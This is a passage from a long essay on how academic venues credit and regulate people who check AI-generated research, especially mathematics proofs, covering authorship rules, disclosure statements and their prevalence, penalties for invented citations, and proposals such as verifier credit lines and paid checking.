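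Human checking still mattered at the conference. Min Min Fong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with AI on a study of San Francisco's policy of reducing towing fees for poorer drivers. The AI sped up the computation but kept giving the wrong date for the start of the policy. A wrong date can ruin a study that compares drivers before and after a policy, and a human had to go back to the source to correct it. This is only one paper, and the conference attracted people who were already enthusiastic about AI, so it can't show how often such errors get through.

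The design shows that a conference can list an AI system as an author and still have humans answer for the paper. Because the system was listed first, a verifier could be added without displacing anyone. Only readers who consulted the form could tell her apart from a human co-author who had supplied the hypothesis.

### A person who only checked

None of these bodies requires authorship for someone who only checked a paper, meaning someone who did not choose the problem, steer the AI, or repair or rewrite the result. The table shows which of them allow it.

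| Body | May she be an author? | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE journals | Probably not; she belongs in the acknowledgements | Whether checking a proof counts as "analysis"; what happens if nobody else qualifies |
| Nature Portfolio journals | No, but yes if she substantively revises the text | How much revision is enough |
| ACM | No | Whether small corrections make her a creator of the work |
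| American Mathematical Society | Only if her contribution is "significant" | What "significant" means |
| NeurIPS, main track | Yes, if she takes full responsibility | Any minimum contribution |
| NeurIPS, position papers | No, if AI wrote the text | How much AI editing is peripheral |
| ICLR | Yes, if the paper discloses the AI's part and she answers for it | Any minimum contribution |
| ACL | Only if the reviewers accept her case for the paper | What would persuade them |
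| arXiv | Yes, with full responsibility for all the contents | Any minimum contribution |
| Agents4Science (2025) | Yes, behind an AI first author | How to record that she checked |

Publishers and archives that judge authorship by contribution tend to exclude a person who checks an AI-produced paper, while those that mainly require someone to take responsibility for the work accept her as an author. The same paper could therefore appear on arXiv with the checker as its sole author and then be ineligible for an ACM journal. If an editor objects to the byline, readers who find the preprint first may never learn of it.

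### What gets punished

Publishers have known about undeclared AI text for years and have seldom acted on it. Glynn collected 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers that contained phrases typical of a chatbot. Major publishers had produced about a fifth of the 500 papers but 88% of the conference papers, mostly through IEEE. Nearly all the publishers in the collection required authors to declare AI use. Journals had corrected very few of the papers, and not always properly. One article on lithium batteries began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", and the journal eventually retracted it. Another, on a treatment for COVID-19, referred to its author's "last knowledge update". Its journal published an erratum but left the sentence in.

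Glynn found the papers by searching for telltale phrases, so the collection can't show what share of the literature is affected. It does show how little some papers were read before publication. Their authors, reviewers and editors all let an obvious remnant through, although the authors had a duty to check the text.

The largest penalty so far fell on people who were supposed to be checking. ICML requires some researchers who submit papers to review other people's in return. For 2026 it had two policies for reviewers, one that prohibited language models and one that allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that it rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers among their authors had broken the rules they had agreed to. (The number of those reviewers is 398 in one version of the post and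 506 in another from ICML.)

ICML penalized the reviewers for breaking a promise to check papers in a particular way, and didn't have to show that any of the reviews was wrong. A journal could do the same with a verifier if it asked her to state how she had checked a result. She would have to be specific, as in "I read every line", because "human verified" is too vague for anyone to hold her to it. ICML's penalty was harsh on co-authors, who lost a paper because of a review they may never have seen.

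NeurIPS was much more lenient when GPTZero found invented citations in at least 53 of its accepted papers. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes its reply that significantly more work was needed to determine what the findings implied. As a practical definition, the post proposes counting a reference as hallucinated if an average reader can't work out in a reasonable time which paper it means. This would allow for a misspelt title but still rule out references with placeholder authors such as "John Smith" and "Jane Doe".

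An author's risk depends more on where the paper is submitted than on the offence. Under arXiv's rule, the same references could count as incontrovertible evidence. If the 53 papers had five authors each, a strict moderator would suspend about 265 people for a year. SIGCSE TS, whose rules quote ACM's, treats invented references as grounds for rejection without review and asks reviewers to check some of the references in each paper.

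According to the headline of Times Higher Education's report on arXiv's suspensions, researchers who spoke to the publication thought them welcome but unenforceable. Sigurðsson's account also suggests that they may be hard to enforce. He says there are plenty of possible tools, but testing and deploying them takes time, and they soon become outdated as AI improves and users adapt.

Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites an estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025. He also tested academic search tools using a sample of 100. They almost never invented references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to confirm each citation. The remaining errors were small mistakes in reference details and citations of real papers that didn't support the claims.

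An author who switches from a chatbot to a better tool can avoid citing works that don't exist, arXiv's clearest evidence of carelessness, without reading any more than before. The agent that wrote Rachel So's later papers already guaranteed that every cited work existed. A moderator can check in a minute whether a reference exists, but would have to read a paper with a perfect bibliography to discover that nobody had read it.

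## Disclosure of AI use, and how far it is practised

Nearly all the bodies that bar AI from the byline also ask authors to disclose how they used it. In a disclosure statement, often placed at the end of the introduction or in the acknowledgements, authors list the AI tools they used and what they used them for. A byline can only include or omit a person, but in a statement authors can explain that AI found the main idea, one person repaired a lemma and another read the whole proof. An editor can print this without deciding which of those people is an author.

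### Vague statements and precise ones

Many journals give authors a sentence to fill in to disclose AI use. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, reproduces the one from his submission to the *Journal of Econometrics*. Authors enter a tool and a reason for using it, then declare that they reviewed and edited the content "as needed" and take full responsibility for it. A mathematician could truthfully enter "to improve readability" or "to prove the main theorem" as the reason, and "as needed" could mean anything from a quick look to three weeks of reading.

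Authors who write their own statements often leave just as much open. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the statements in 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Some authors reported using AI for "data generation" without specifying which data, or for "research discussion". Most wrote that AI "assisted", which could describe any share of the work. Leysen and colleagues point out that one could also say a co-author who ran nearly all the experiments helped to run them.

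In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, Hendrik De Bie (2026), a mathematician at Ghent University, thinks a statement on AI use should resemble a methodology section. He asks authors who used AI for mathematics to state which models they used, for which section, theorem or lemma, and whether the AI was exploring, proving or reviewing. He also wants them to disclose money or early access from AI companies. He considers even "proofreading" too vague, since it may mean correcting the English or looking for errors in the argument.

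Readers learn almost nothing from a statement that two authors "used AI tools to assist with the research". If the authors instead name the model that found the proof of Lemma 4, say that they supplied the rest, and identify which of them checked the lemma line by line, readers can tell which part was machine-generated and whom to ask about it. The *mathAIdisclose* package on CTAN, written by Maximilian Kaipel for the typesetting system LaTeX, helps authors attach such a disclosure to a numbered lemma, theorem or definition.

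Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, surveyed 109 computer scientists. In a disclosure statement, 71% expected authors to accept responsibility and 62% expected a description of human oversight, while fewer than half cared which model was used. Respondents also rated how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Their ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when a human led and checked closely. A result that an AI produced and a human carefully checked combines a factor that raised the ratings with one that lowered them, and the survey didn't ask about that combination.

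### De Bie's survey of mathematics papers

De Bie wanted to know how many mathematicians already use AI and tell their readers. From September 14 to 18, 2026, he checked every new arXiv submission in classical analysis and representation theory, the two areas he follows for his research, including papers cross-listed from other areas. He looked for a statement about AI use in each paper and sorted what he found.

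| Area | Papers | No statement | No AI used | AI for language, typesetting or figures only | AI for the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical analysis | 76 | 42 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Representation theory | 76 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Both | 152 | 85 | 6 | 8 | 53 |
| Share | 100% | 55.9% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 34.9% |

He also wrote individually to the authors of every paper, about 300 people. He asked those without a statement to add one, even if they had used no AI, and thanked the others, sometimes suggesting improvements. Of the 33 replies he had received when he published the results, several promised a statement in the next revision. (Some of the replies were themselves AI-generated. De Bie wrote all his emails by hand.)

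Papers with no statement on AI use are the hardest to interpret. If none of their authors used AI for the mathematics, the share of all papers that involved such use is 35%, and if all of them did, it is 91%. De Bie thinks 35% is probably too low. Of the 67 papers with a statement, 61 reported some use of AI, but that proportion can't be applied to the rest, because people who used no AI have less reason to include a statement.

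The sample covers one week in two areas. Even if that week was typical, the share reporting mathematical use could be anywhere from about 27% to 43% because of chance alone. The week came just after the Navier–Stokes announcement, which may have prompted some authors to think about disclosure. The survey can't show how much of the mathematics the AI did in each paper, or how well anybody checked it.

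A much larger count suggests that the two areas are not unusual. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, had a language model search the text of all 32,944 mathematics submissions to arXiv from March 1 to August 20 for disclosures, and required it to quote the evidence. The share of papers disclosing any AI use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August. The share in which AI did something substantive, such as constructing or verifying a proof, rose from 1.39% to 14.09%. Over the whole period, the share with substantive use was 7.9% in classical analysis and 5.6% in representation theory, close to the 5.2% average for all mathematics. It was 11.7% in combinatorics and 1.9% in numerical analysis.

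De Bie's figures for the two areas four weeks later are far higher, at 37% and 33%. Rapid growth must explain part of the difference, since the earlier figures average over nearly six months. But De Bie also counted cross-listed papers and sorted the statements himself, perhaps using a broader definition of mathematical use.

The definition of a substantial contribution affects how many preprints are counted as disclosing one. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, covered largely the same preprints as Jin and colleagues and found almost the same overall rate of disclosed AI use for August. But by her count only 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution, less than half of their 14%.

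### Other fields

Disclosure is much rarer in most journals. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had AI policies, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. They searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found a disclosure in only 76, or 0.1%. By the first quarter of 2025 the disclosure rate had reached 0.43%, but they estimated that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it.

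The 0.1% is probably too low. He and Bu worked mostly from open-access copies and counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, so they may have missed the separate declarations that Elsevier asks for. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which included subscription articles, found disclosure statements in 1.1% of engineering papers from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025, mostly in Elsevier journals. The ratio of 40 to 1 is also hard to interpret, because the method can't distinguish a paper that AI wrote from one whose English it polished, and many journals exempt grammar checks from disclosure.

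Few authors disclose AI use, even when journals require them to say whether they used it. Two research letters in *JAMA*, which Awesome Capital (2026) summarises, examined submissions to medical journals with this requirement. Perlis and colleagues found that authors disclosed AI use in about 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts sent to JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025. Schroter and colleagues found disclosure in 5.7% of manuscripts sent to BMJ journals in 2024. In biology, by contrast, Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that 17% of preprints now acknowledge language models.

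Computer scientists disclose far more. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR for 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR made such statements compulsory for 2027. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of them, and none denied using AI. In 61 of those papers AI helped at most with the text and similar tasks, and in 24 it did research work largely on its own.

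High disclosure rates don't guarantee useful statements. Authors most often disclosed editing, which Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents considered one of the least important uses to report. Most respondents expected a statement to include an acceptance of responsibility, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones included this. Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained the same statement, word for word, that a language model had played no part in the ideas or analysis. Shared authors didn't explain the repetition, and the detector Pangram classed the statement as AI-generated. Many of the 95 groups may have been telling the truth, but readers have no reason to rely on a copied assurance.

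### Why authors hold back

The most common explanation for not disclosing AI use is fear of losing standing. He and Bu suggest that authors expect editors and reviewers to doubt their originality, and the headline of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) gives the same explanation. But He and Bu didn't interview anybody, and they also list ignorance of new rules and uncertainty about which uses count. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, Matsubara (2026) writes that authors may feel trapped, because they may worry that a polished manuscript with a disclosure will get lower marks, or that a journal will ask why they didn't use AI to improve awkward English.

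Unclear rules make it easier to justify not disclosing AI use. *Generative AI in Publishing* notes that a general duty of transparency doesn't settle whether authors must report language editing, keep their prompts or describe how an idea developed over many exchanges. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, which looks at health professions education journals, warns that researchers who disclose inappropriately risk their reputations.

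De Bie heard from several mathematicians who disclose AI use but refuse to name the model. Guo justifies this by arguing that authors should describe what a tool did without advertising a product. He would keep exact details in a separate record for readers who need to reproduce the work. That is reasonable for language editing. For a machine-generated proof, omitting the model's name and version removes information relevant to credit, because they help readers judge what the model could have found unaided and which earlier papers it might have drawn on.

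Other researchers think that tools need no mention, though they mostly object to disclosing help with writing. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, reports that Harlan Krumholz, editor of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, doesn't require disclosure because authors are responsible for what they publish anyway. Krumholz still wants the methods to describe any AI used to conduct the research. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) similarly recommends giving details when AI is used for analysis or code, but generally not when it is used for prose. Under either position, authors would still need to disclose that AI had found their main result.

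### How disclosure changes readers' judgement

Authors have some grounds for worrying that disclosure will hurt their standing. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, showed 261 people several kinds of writing and found that disclosing AI involvement worsened their view of the author, though less so among people who knew more about AI. The participants weren't refereeing research, however. Leysen and colleagues cite a contrasting study by Akpinar and colleagues, in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts higher when they knew how much AI had contributed than when they had to guess. Readers who already suspect AI use may prefer to be told.

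Leysen and colleagues ran the most direct test of how disclosing AI use affects reviews, though their reviewers were AI systems, which conferences increasingly use alongside people. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR and made up to nine versions of each, changing only the AI-use statement. Six AI systems produced 23,652 reviews, rating the papers from 0 to 10. Statements that AI had helped with writing, coding or research feedback made no significant difference to the ratings. A statement that AI had written the entire paper lowered the average rating from every reviewer, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

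The version between these extremes comes closest to a verifier's situation. It described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the main text, "with the authors reviewing each step". Three of the six reviewers gave papers significantly lower scores for it, by 0.11 to 0.48 points. Leysen and colleagues also simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers. Adding the statement led to the rejection of 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than simply reviewing them again. Two of the reviewers that didn't penalise an unnamed agent did so when the statement named it as ChatGPT, which gives authors a practical reason not to name the model.

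The experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use and no OpenAI model as a reviewer, and it can't show which part of the agent statement caused the penalty. Its results also can't be extended to human reviewers. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody has tested whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. Still, an author whose agent did everything has an incentive to write that AI "assisted" and so avoid the penalty that a franker colleague would receive.

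Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences collect disclosure statements without showing them to AI reviewers. This would protect honest authors but deprive those reviewers of a useful guide to where errors might be. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* recommends disclosure partly because it makes a paper easier to review.

### Compulsory statements

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, became convinced that disclosure was urgent while reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) reports that at least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were obviously bad. The rest were harder to spot, and one earned good scores from experts who read its polished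 opening pages before anyone noticed that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether a machine-written paper could get past referees, and planned to use the reviews to train their system.

SODA required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer says its policy looked sensible but was too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few of those who meant well gave enough detail to help. He therefore wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to make detailed disclosure compulsory, and researchers to treat it as part of the research. He thinks authors should give more detail than strictly necessary when in doubt. He doesn't expect detailed disclosure to solve every problem.

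Turner, who requires disclosures from his own students, doubts that anyone can enforce such a rule. Software may flag machine-written prose, but it can't detect an argument that someone got from a chatbot and wrote up in their own words. Only honest authors end up having to explain themselves, because dishonest ones don't disclose their AI use.

Turner is right that a longer form won't stop a determined liar, and the people who experimented on SODA's referees would presumably have lied on it. Detailed disclosure still helps. If honest authors list which proofs a machine produced, referees know which pages to read first and are less likely to miss an empty proof on page 30 because the introduction was good. A conference can also punish a specific false claim, such as "both authors checked Section 5", more easily than a vague one.

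The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers. The section would cover proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models. The Declaration also asks reviewers to be open about their own use of AI. Laboratory scientists can disclose AI use in their methods section, and Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, proposes that they list AI tools there like any other instrument. Mathematics papers usually have no methods section, so they have no obvious place to disclose AI use.

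Publishers, unlike the Declaration, can make disclosure compulsory. According to De Bie, Springer has told the editorial board of a journal he serves that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. The medical journals' experience suggests that a compulsory question alone may produce few admissions, and ICLR's suggests that a compulsory section will produce many statements of uneven quality. How informative Springer's statements are will depend largely on whether authors have to specify the theorem and the kind of use.

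### Who keeps the credit

A full statement of how AI was used makes the byline much less important to someone reading the paper itself. Whatever a reader thinks an author should be, the note in the spanning-tree paper lets them decide how much to admire Khanna, Putterman and Song.

But citations leave the note out, as Zadeh's did. Jin and colleagues counted, in the arXiv papers that disclosed substantive AI use, 510 claims to have fully settled a named open problem. arXiv accepts only human authors, so mathematicians will cite those results under human names and without the note, even where a machine found the whole proof.

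Disclosing AI use avoids deceiving readers, which is a real improvement on ghost authorship. But someone who only prompted the AI can write an impeccable disclosure statement and get the same line on a CV as someone who spent two years finding a proof. Lazić's professor was open about his student's work, and his sole authorship was still unfair. A candid statement makes the byline honest, but it doesn't change who gets credit unless the people who award jobs and grants read it.

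## Verifier as a separate credit

Researchers who cite a paper repeat the names on its byline but leave out the note explaining each person's role. Several people have therefore proposed that papers name whoever checked them on a separate line, and that journals keep the byline for people who produced the result.

### Contributors and guarantors

In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel argued in *JAMA* that medical journals should abandon authorship. Each paper would list its contributors and what each had done, and would name one or more of them as guarantors, who would have to answer for the whole paper before and after publication. The three were worried about long bylines on which nobody could tell who had done the work or who would defend it.

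Rennie and colleagues' guarantor resembles a verifier, but they expected guarantors to have contributed substantially to the research as well as to have taken extra trouble to oversee and double-check all of it. A mathematician who had only checked a machine's proof wouldn't have qualified. Schuklenk dropped the contribution requirement when he revived the idea for AI-drafted manuscripts.

Medical journals adopted the easier half of the proposal. Many print a list of contributions, and *The BMJ* asks for a named guarantor, but they all kept the byline. Nearly thirty years later, researchers still count and cite authors, which suggests that a new credit is more likely to survive alongside authorship than to replace it.

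CRediT's validation role already credits checking separately to some extent. But journals usually collect roles only from people on the byline, so a checker who isn't an author usually can't receive it. ACM's preference for using CRediT roles in acknowledgements would solve that. The role also doesn't distinguish someone who reran a script in ten minutes from someone who spent three weeks reading a proof.

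### ProofForum and Palomar

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician at the University of Naples, has built a website to test a fuller scheme. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a public collection of AI-generated proofs, like a GitHub for mathematics. Readers could report a gap, point out that a result is already known, simplify an argument, explain its main idea, or certify that it appears correct. Trombetti hopes a proof would gradually gain the confidence of many mathematicians instead of depending on the reputation of whoever prompted it.

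Trombetti begins with a case in which someone chooses a problem, prompts a model hundreds of times and selects the best argument. Another mathematician then spends several days understanding it, repairs a gap, rewrites the proof and checks the references. He suggests that the people who generate, verify and rewrite a result perhaps shouldn't automatically get the same kind of credit, though all of their work may deserve a place in the record. He doesn't say how much each role is worth, or whether any of them amounts to authorship.

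Trombetti has already submitted AI-generated papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory, and he admits that he hasn't checked every detail. Clear evidence that he hadn't checked the model's output could get him suspended from arXiv for a year. On ProofForum, he can post the proofs as unchecked, without claiming to have verified them. He also hopes to save computation, because researchers could look up what machines had already tried before running another on the same problem.

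It's less clear who will do the reading. Somebody has to care enough about a problem in the Kourovka Notebook to spend days checking a stranger's AI output, and no university is known to reward that work. Certificates from many readers would also be weaker evidence than they seem if most of those readers had relied on the first certificate.

Trombetti mentions a different kind of record, a registry called Palomar, which holds mathematics verified in Lean along with the means to check it. He welcomes it but thinks formal proof solves only part of the problem, since mathematicians also want to know which hypothesis is essential to the proof and what they could reuse elsewhere. Such a registry has less need for human verifiers, because a program checks every inference, but it could still name the person who compared the formal statement with the theorem in the paper. This credit would be small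 but unusually precise, and anyone who doubted it could repeat the comparison in an afternoon.

### Credit for rewriting

Trombetti uses the word "humanization" for turning a machine's argument into something people can learn from. This includes cutting detours, filling in missing steps and connecting the argument to earlier work. He thinks someone makes a real intellectual contribution by reducing fifty pages to a clear five, or by finding a useful lemma in the middle of a machine's proof and explaining it.

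Others would make this work central to the profession. Ng (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Bonn, opposes any use of language models because of their environmental impact and the conduct of the companies that make them. But in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* he asks readers to imagine a future with them. Borrowing from the mathematician William Thurston, he proposes defining a mathematician as someone who tries to advance human understanding of mathematics, and changing how mathematicians earn credit to match.

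De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, defining a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from. On that definition, the machine hasn't proved anything until somebody makes its argument intelligible, so the person who rewrites it might be the first to prove the theorem and a strong candidate for its author. That is hard to accept when Lean has confirmed the result and the rewriter started with every idea in front of her. The nine mathematicians who digested the unit distance proof did this work thoroughly and still attributed the theorem to OpenAI's model.

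Rewriting has the same weakness as checking, since a better model may do it. Guo says AI is good at filling in omitted steps and tidying notation, and AGMAI wants companies to have a model rewrite each proof before releasing it. Human rewriters can expect credit only for what they add to that version.

When rewriting is credited separately, the verifier may not have checked the proof that readers see. She might check the machine's fifty pages, and a colleague might then drop a condition while cutting them to five. Any line that says she verified the paper has to specify which version she read, and she should read the rewritten one before she signs.

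### Journals that name a checker

Chemists have had a credit line like this for about a century. *Organic Syntheses*, a journal of recipes for making chemical compounds, publishes a procedure only after chemists in the laboratory of one of its editors have repeated it. The journal prints their names on the first page after the words "Checked by", separately from the authors' names. The checkers get public credit and put their reputations behind the recipe, and readers can see that they didn't invent it.

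CODECHECK, an initiative started by Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen, recruits people to rerun the code behind computational research papers. The checker then publishes a signed certificate with a permanent identifier, so other researchers can cite the check separately from the paper.

Both schemes rely on tests with a fairly clear outcome, such as whether a reaction gives the stated yield. A mathematician who reads a proof and finds no error has no comparable result to show. Both schemes also add a check to work that already has human authors.

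Mathematics journals don't ordinarily print such a line. The label that Lazić complained about, "AI generated, human verified", is worded similarly but names nobody. Sawin came closer by naming Sellke and Sawhney as the verifiers of the unit distance proof, though in the introduction to his own paper. Go Check Yourself's audit of the invariant subspace proof is more like a CODECHECK certificate, a separate document under the checker's own name.

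### Why a separate line might be better

A "verified by" line would describe papers such as the one on spanning trees more accurately than a byline does. If the title page had listed Khanna, Putterman and Song as verifiers, Zadeh might well not have written that they "proved" the bound.

A separate verifier credit would also keep people's names off discoveries they didn't make. After OpenAI's October release, The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quoted the mathematician Alex Kontorovich: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Whoever confirms such a result deserves thanks, but a byline that made her look like its discoverer would be absurd and would probably embarrass her.

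The other argument is that checking is becoming scarce. Tao says that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance, and that human checking and understanding may not keep up, according to 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), a Chinese report on the October release. The report also describes Justin Solomon, an associate dean of engineering at MIT, admitting on a podcast that he gave up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof after the opening pages. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU's Committee on Publishing, told Scientific American that AI can be very useful in mathematics but that the benefit is getting small "compared to the huge mess around it". Editors now receive more AI proofs than they can vet. If the field is short of checking, it makes little sense to reward people only for producing more papers.

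In *A living scientific record*, Gubinelli (2026), a mathematician at Oxford, makes this case for research in general. He lists six kinds of contribution: original results, reviews, comments, comparisons, rereadings of older work, and "distillations" that bring out the main idea. He says only original results get full recognition today. He wants the record to show "who examined what, and on what evidence", and he wants each reviewer to state what they checked. A verifier could do this in one sentence, for example by saying that she read Sections 2 to 5 line by line and took the cited theorems on trust.

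The byline can damage research outside mathematics too. In *A protocol for attributable modular research contribution* (Akamatsu, 2026), the cell biologist Matt Akamatsu describes a 2020 project to see how the proteins of the COVID-19 virus change human cells. Twelve trainees from four laboratories volunteered and collected 11 terabytes of microscope images. The project collapsed when they had to write it up and settle who would be first author. Those lower on the list lost their reason to contribute, and Akamatsu, the likely first author, couldn't handle everyone's data alone. The data remain unpublished. He now works on a system for publishing and crediting smaller pieces of research.

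This is one story from someone promoting an alternative, and Akamatsu also blames the workload. Still, it suggests that people will do a lot of careful work without being listed as authors, as long as they are offered some other reward.

### Whether anyone would count it

Universities evaluate researchers by authorship. If a checker accepts a separate credit instead, hiring committees may never see it, because databases index bylines and mostly ignore acknowledgements. Akamatsu, an assistant professor without tenure, writes that colleagues advise waiting for tenure before trying to change the system, and that he worries about what will happen to his trainees under the old metrics.

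One way to credit a verifier is to publish the check as a separate document. A CODECHECK certificate has its own identifier, and a mathematician's report on a proof could have one too, with her name as its author. She wrote the report, so no authorship rule prevents this. The companion paper on the unit distance proof worked this way, and its nine signatories can list it on their CVs like any other paper. A report that says only "I read it and found no errors" would look insubstantial by comparison, but it would still be easier to find than a name in an acknowledgement.

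This only moves the problem to the committee, which has to decide what such a report is worth. It may decide that three weeks of checking is worth less than three weeks spent on one's own theorem, and in many cases that would be reasonable. But if committees give checking no credit, checkers will keep asking for authorship, since it will be the only credit that committees reward.

A more awkward problem is that a credit line on a finished paper rewards only checkers who approve. Suppose a mathematician spends five days on a machine's proof and finds that the central step is false. She has helped the field, probably more than if the proof had been right, but the paper is never published, so she gets no credit. A checker who knows this has a reason to be lenient. ProofForum would reduce the problem by keeping the failed proof and her objection together in public. Gubinelli's category of comments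 also includes remarks that a step doesn't follow and accounts of approaches that failed.

### Whether readers could trust it

A verifier can lend her name as easily as an author can. Dolores-Cuenca imagines a mill that sells correct papers, but nothing would stop a worse one from selling false papers with a verifier's signature. An unscrupulous person with a doctorate could sign one a day.

A signature that states its scope is harder to sell, since a journal could punish a false one as ICML punished its reviewers.

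Separate credits would also let readers judge verifiers over time, which bylines don't allow. If a database listed everything a person had vouched for, readers could see that he had signed thirty long proofs in a month, or, after a few years, that serious errors had turned up in six of his forty papers and in none of a colleague's. Nobody currently has figures like these, and without them it is hard to say how much to trust any human check. The figures would miss errors in papers nobody reads and would be unfair to people who take on the hardest proofs, but they would still be better evidence of a verifier's reliability than a job title.

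Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. In November, Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported that a mathematician at Anthropic said he had solved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model, Claude. Associated Press counted this as the second such announcement from the AI industry within a few months. When a company's staff verify its model's theorem, their employer profits if they confirm it. They may be excellent mathematicians and honest, and often they are the only people who have had time to read the proof.

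Medical journals handle conflicts of interest by requiring authors to declare their interests, and a verifier's line could include her employer for the same reason. Companies can also ask outsiders to look. In September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with an independent group, AGMAI, on how to review and communicate results. AGMAI gives advice and doesn't check proofs. A better example of an outside check is the Lean project and the Mathlib Initiative's review of the Riemann proof's formal statement. Formal verification reduces the conflict of interest considerably, since anybody can run the program again. It doesn't help when a company's staff judge whether their own result is new, which is what OpenAI's critics complained about in August.

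### Papers with verifiers and no author

Under present rules, many venues would not publish a paper that named two verifiers and no human author. ICMJE and ACM require human authors, and arXiv requires someone to sign. A paper with a correct theorem could therefore be rejected for having an honest "verified by" line, even though it would be accepted if it listed the verifiers, slightly dishonestly, as authors.

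A change in OpenAI's approach suggests a way around this. In October the company released three more results, on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry, a basic assumption about how long certain computations must take, and the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the results. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each result.

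Scientists already deposit data sets in repositories and cite them without treating them as papers. Researchers could deposit a machine's proof the same way, under the model's name, with the prompter and the verifiers listed beside it. The journal would publish the article that a person writes about the proof, and that person would be the article's author in the ordinary sense. Nobody would have to decide whether a verifier is an author, because the proof itself wouldn't need an author.

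Comparing the proof to raw data is a little generous to the company. Laboratories generally understand how they collected their data before they publish it, whereas the difficult work on this proof begins after its release. Calling an unread proof "raw data" treats it as a finished product and leaves other people to make it useful, and mathematicians might reasonably ask who pays for that work.

### Paying people to check

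The Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million programme on October 15, nine days after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic are providing the money and resources, including $5 million from OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the programme is meant to help researchers assess and discuss AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. The foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give the successful applicants access to AI tools and computing.

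As for the rest of the money, 新智元 reports that Anthropic promised $5 million in cash, computing and access to Claude, but EconoTimes writes that the announcements give no separate figures for Anthropic or the foundation. So the amount available to pay for people's time is probably well below $15 million.

Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented OpenAI's $5 million pledge as a response to angry mathematicians and quoted the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) divided the pledge by the number of manuscripts and got about $7,000 each, enough to pay an expert consultant for perhaps seven days.

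Seven days would be more than enough to check some of the papers and far too little for others. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computation for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. Paying somebody to read one paper for a week would cost 7 to 70 times as much, and many results come with more than one paper. If models get cheaper and mathematicians don't, the ratio will grow.

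The calculation only illustrates the scale, because the programme doesn't pay by the paper. To get funding, a mathematician has to join a workshop or win an award for a proposal, so the money will probably reach organised groups more easily than a lone reader.

Paying for each check would have one clear advantage over giving credit, because an employer can pay the same fee whether the checker approves the proof or finds it false. That removes the incentive to be lenient, provided the company doesn't choose its checkers and drop the strict ones. AGMAI wanted independent nonprofit institutions to decide who gets the companies' money. The Simons Foundation's role meets that condition reasonably well, although the foundation is also a partner in the programme.

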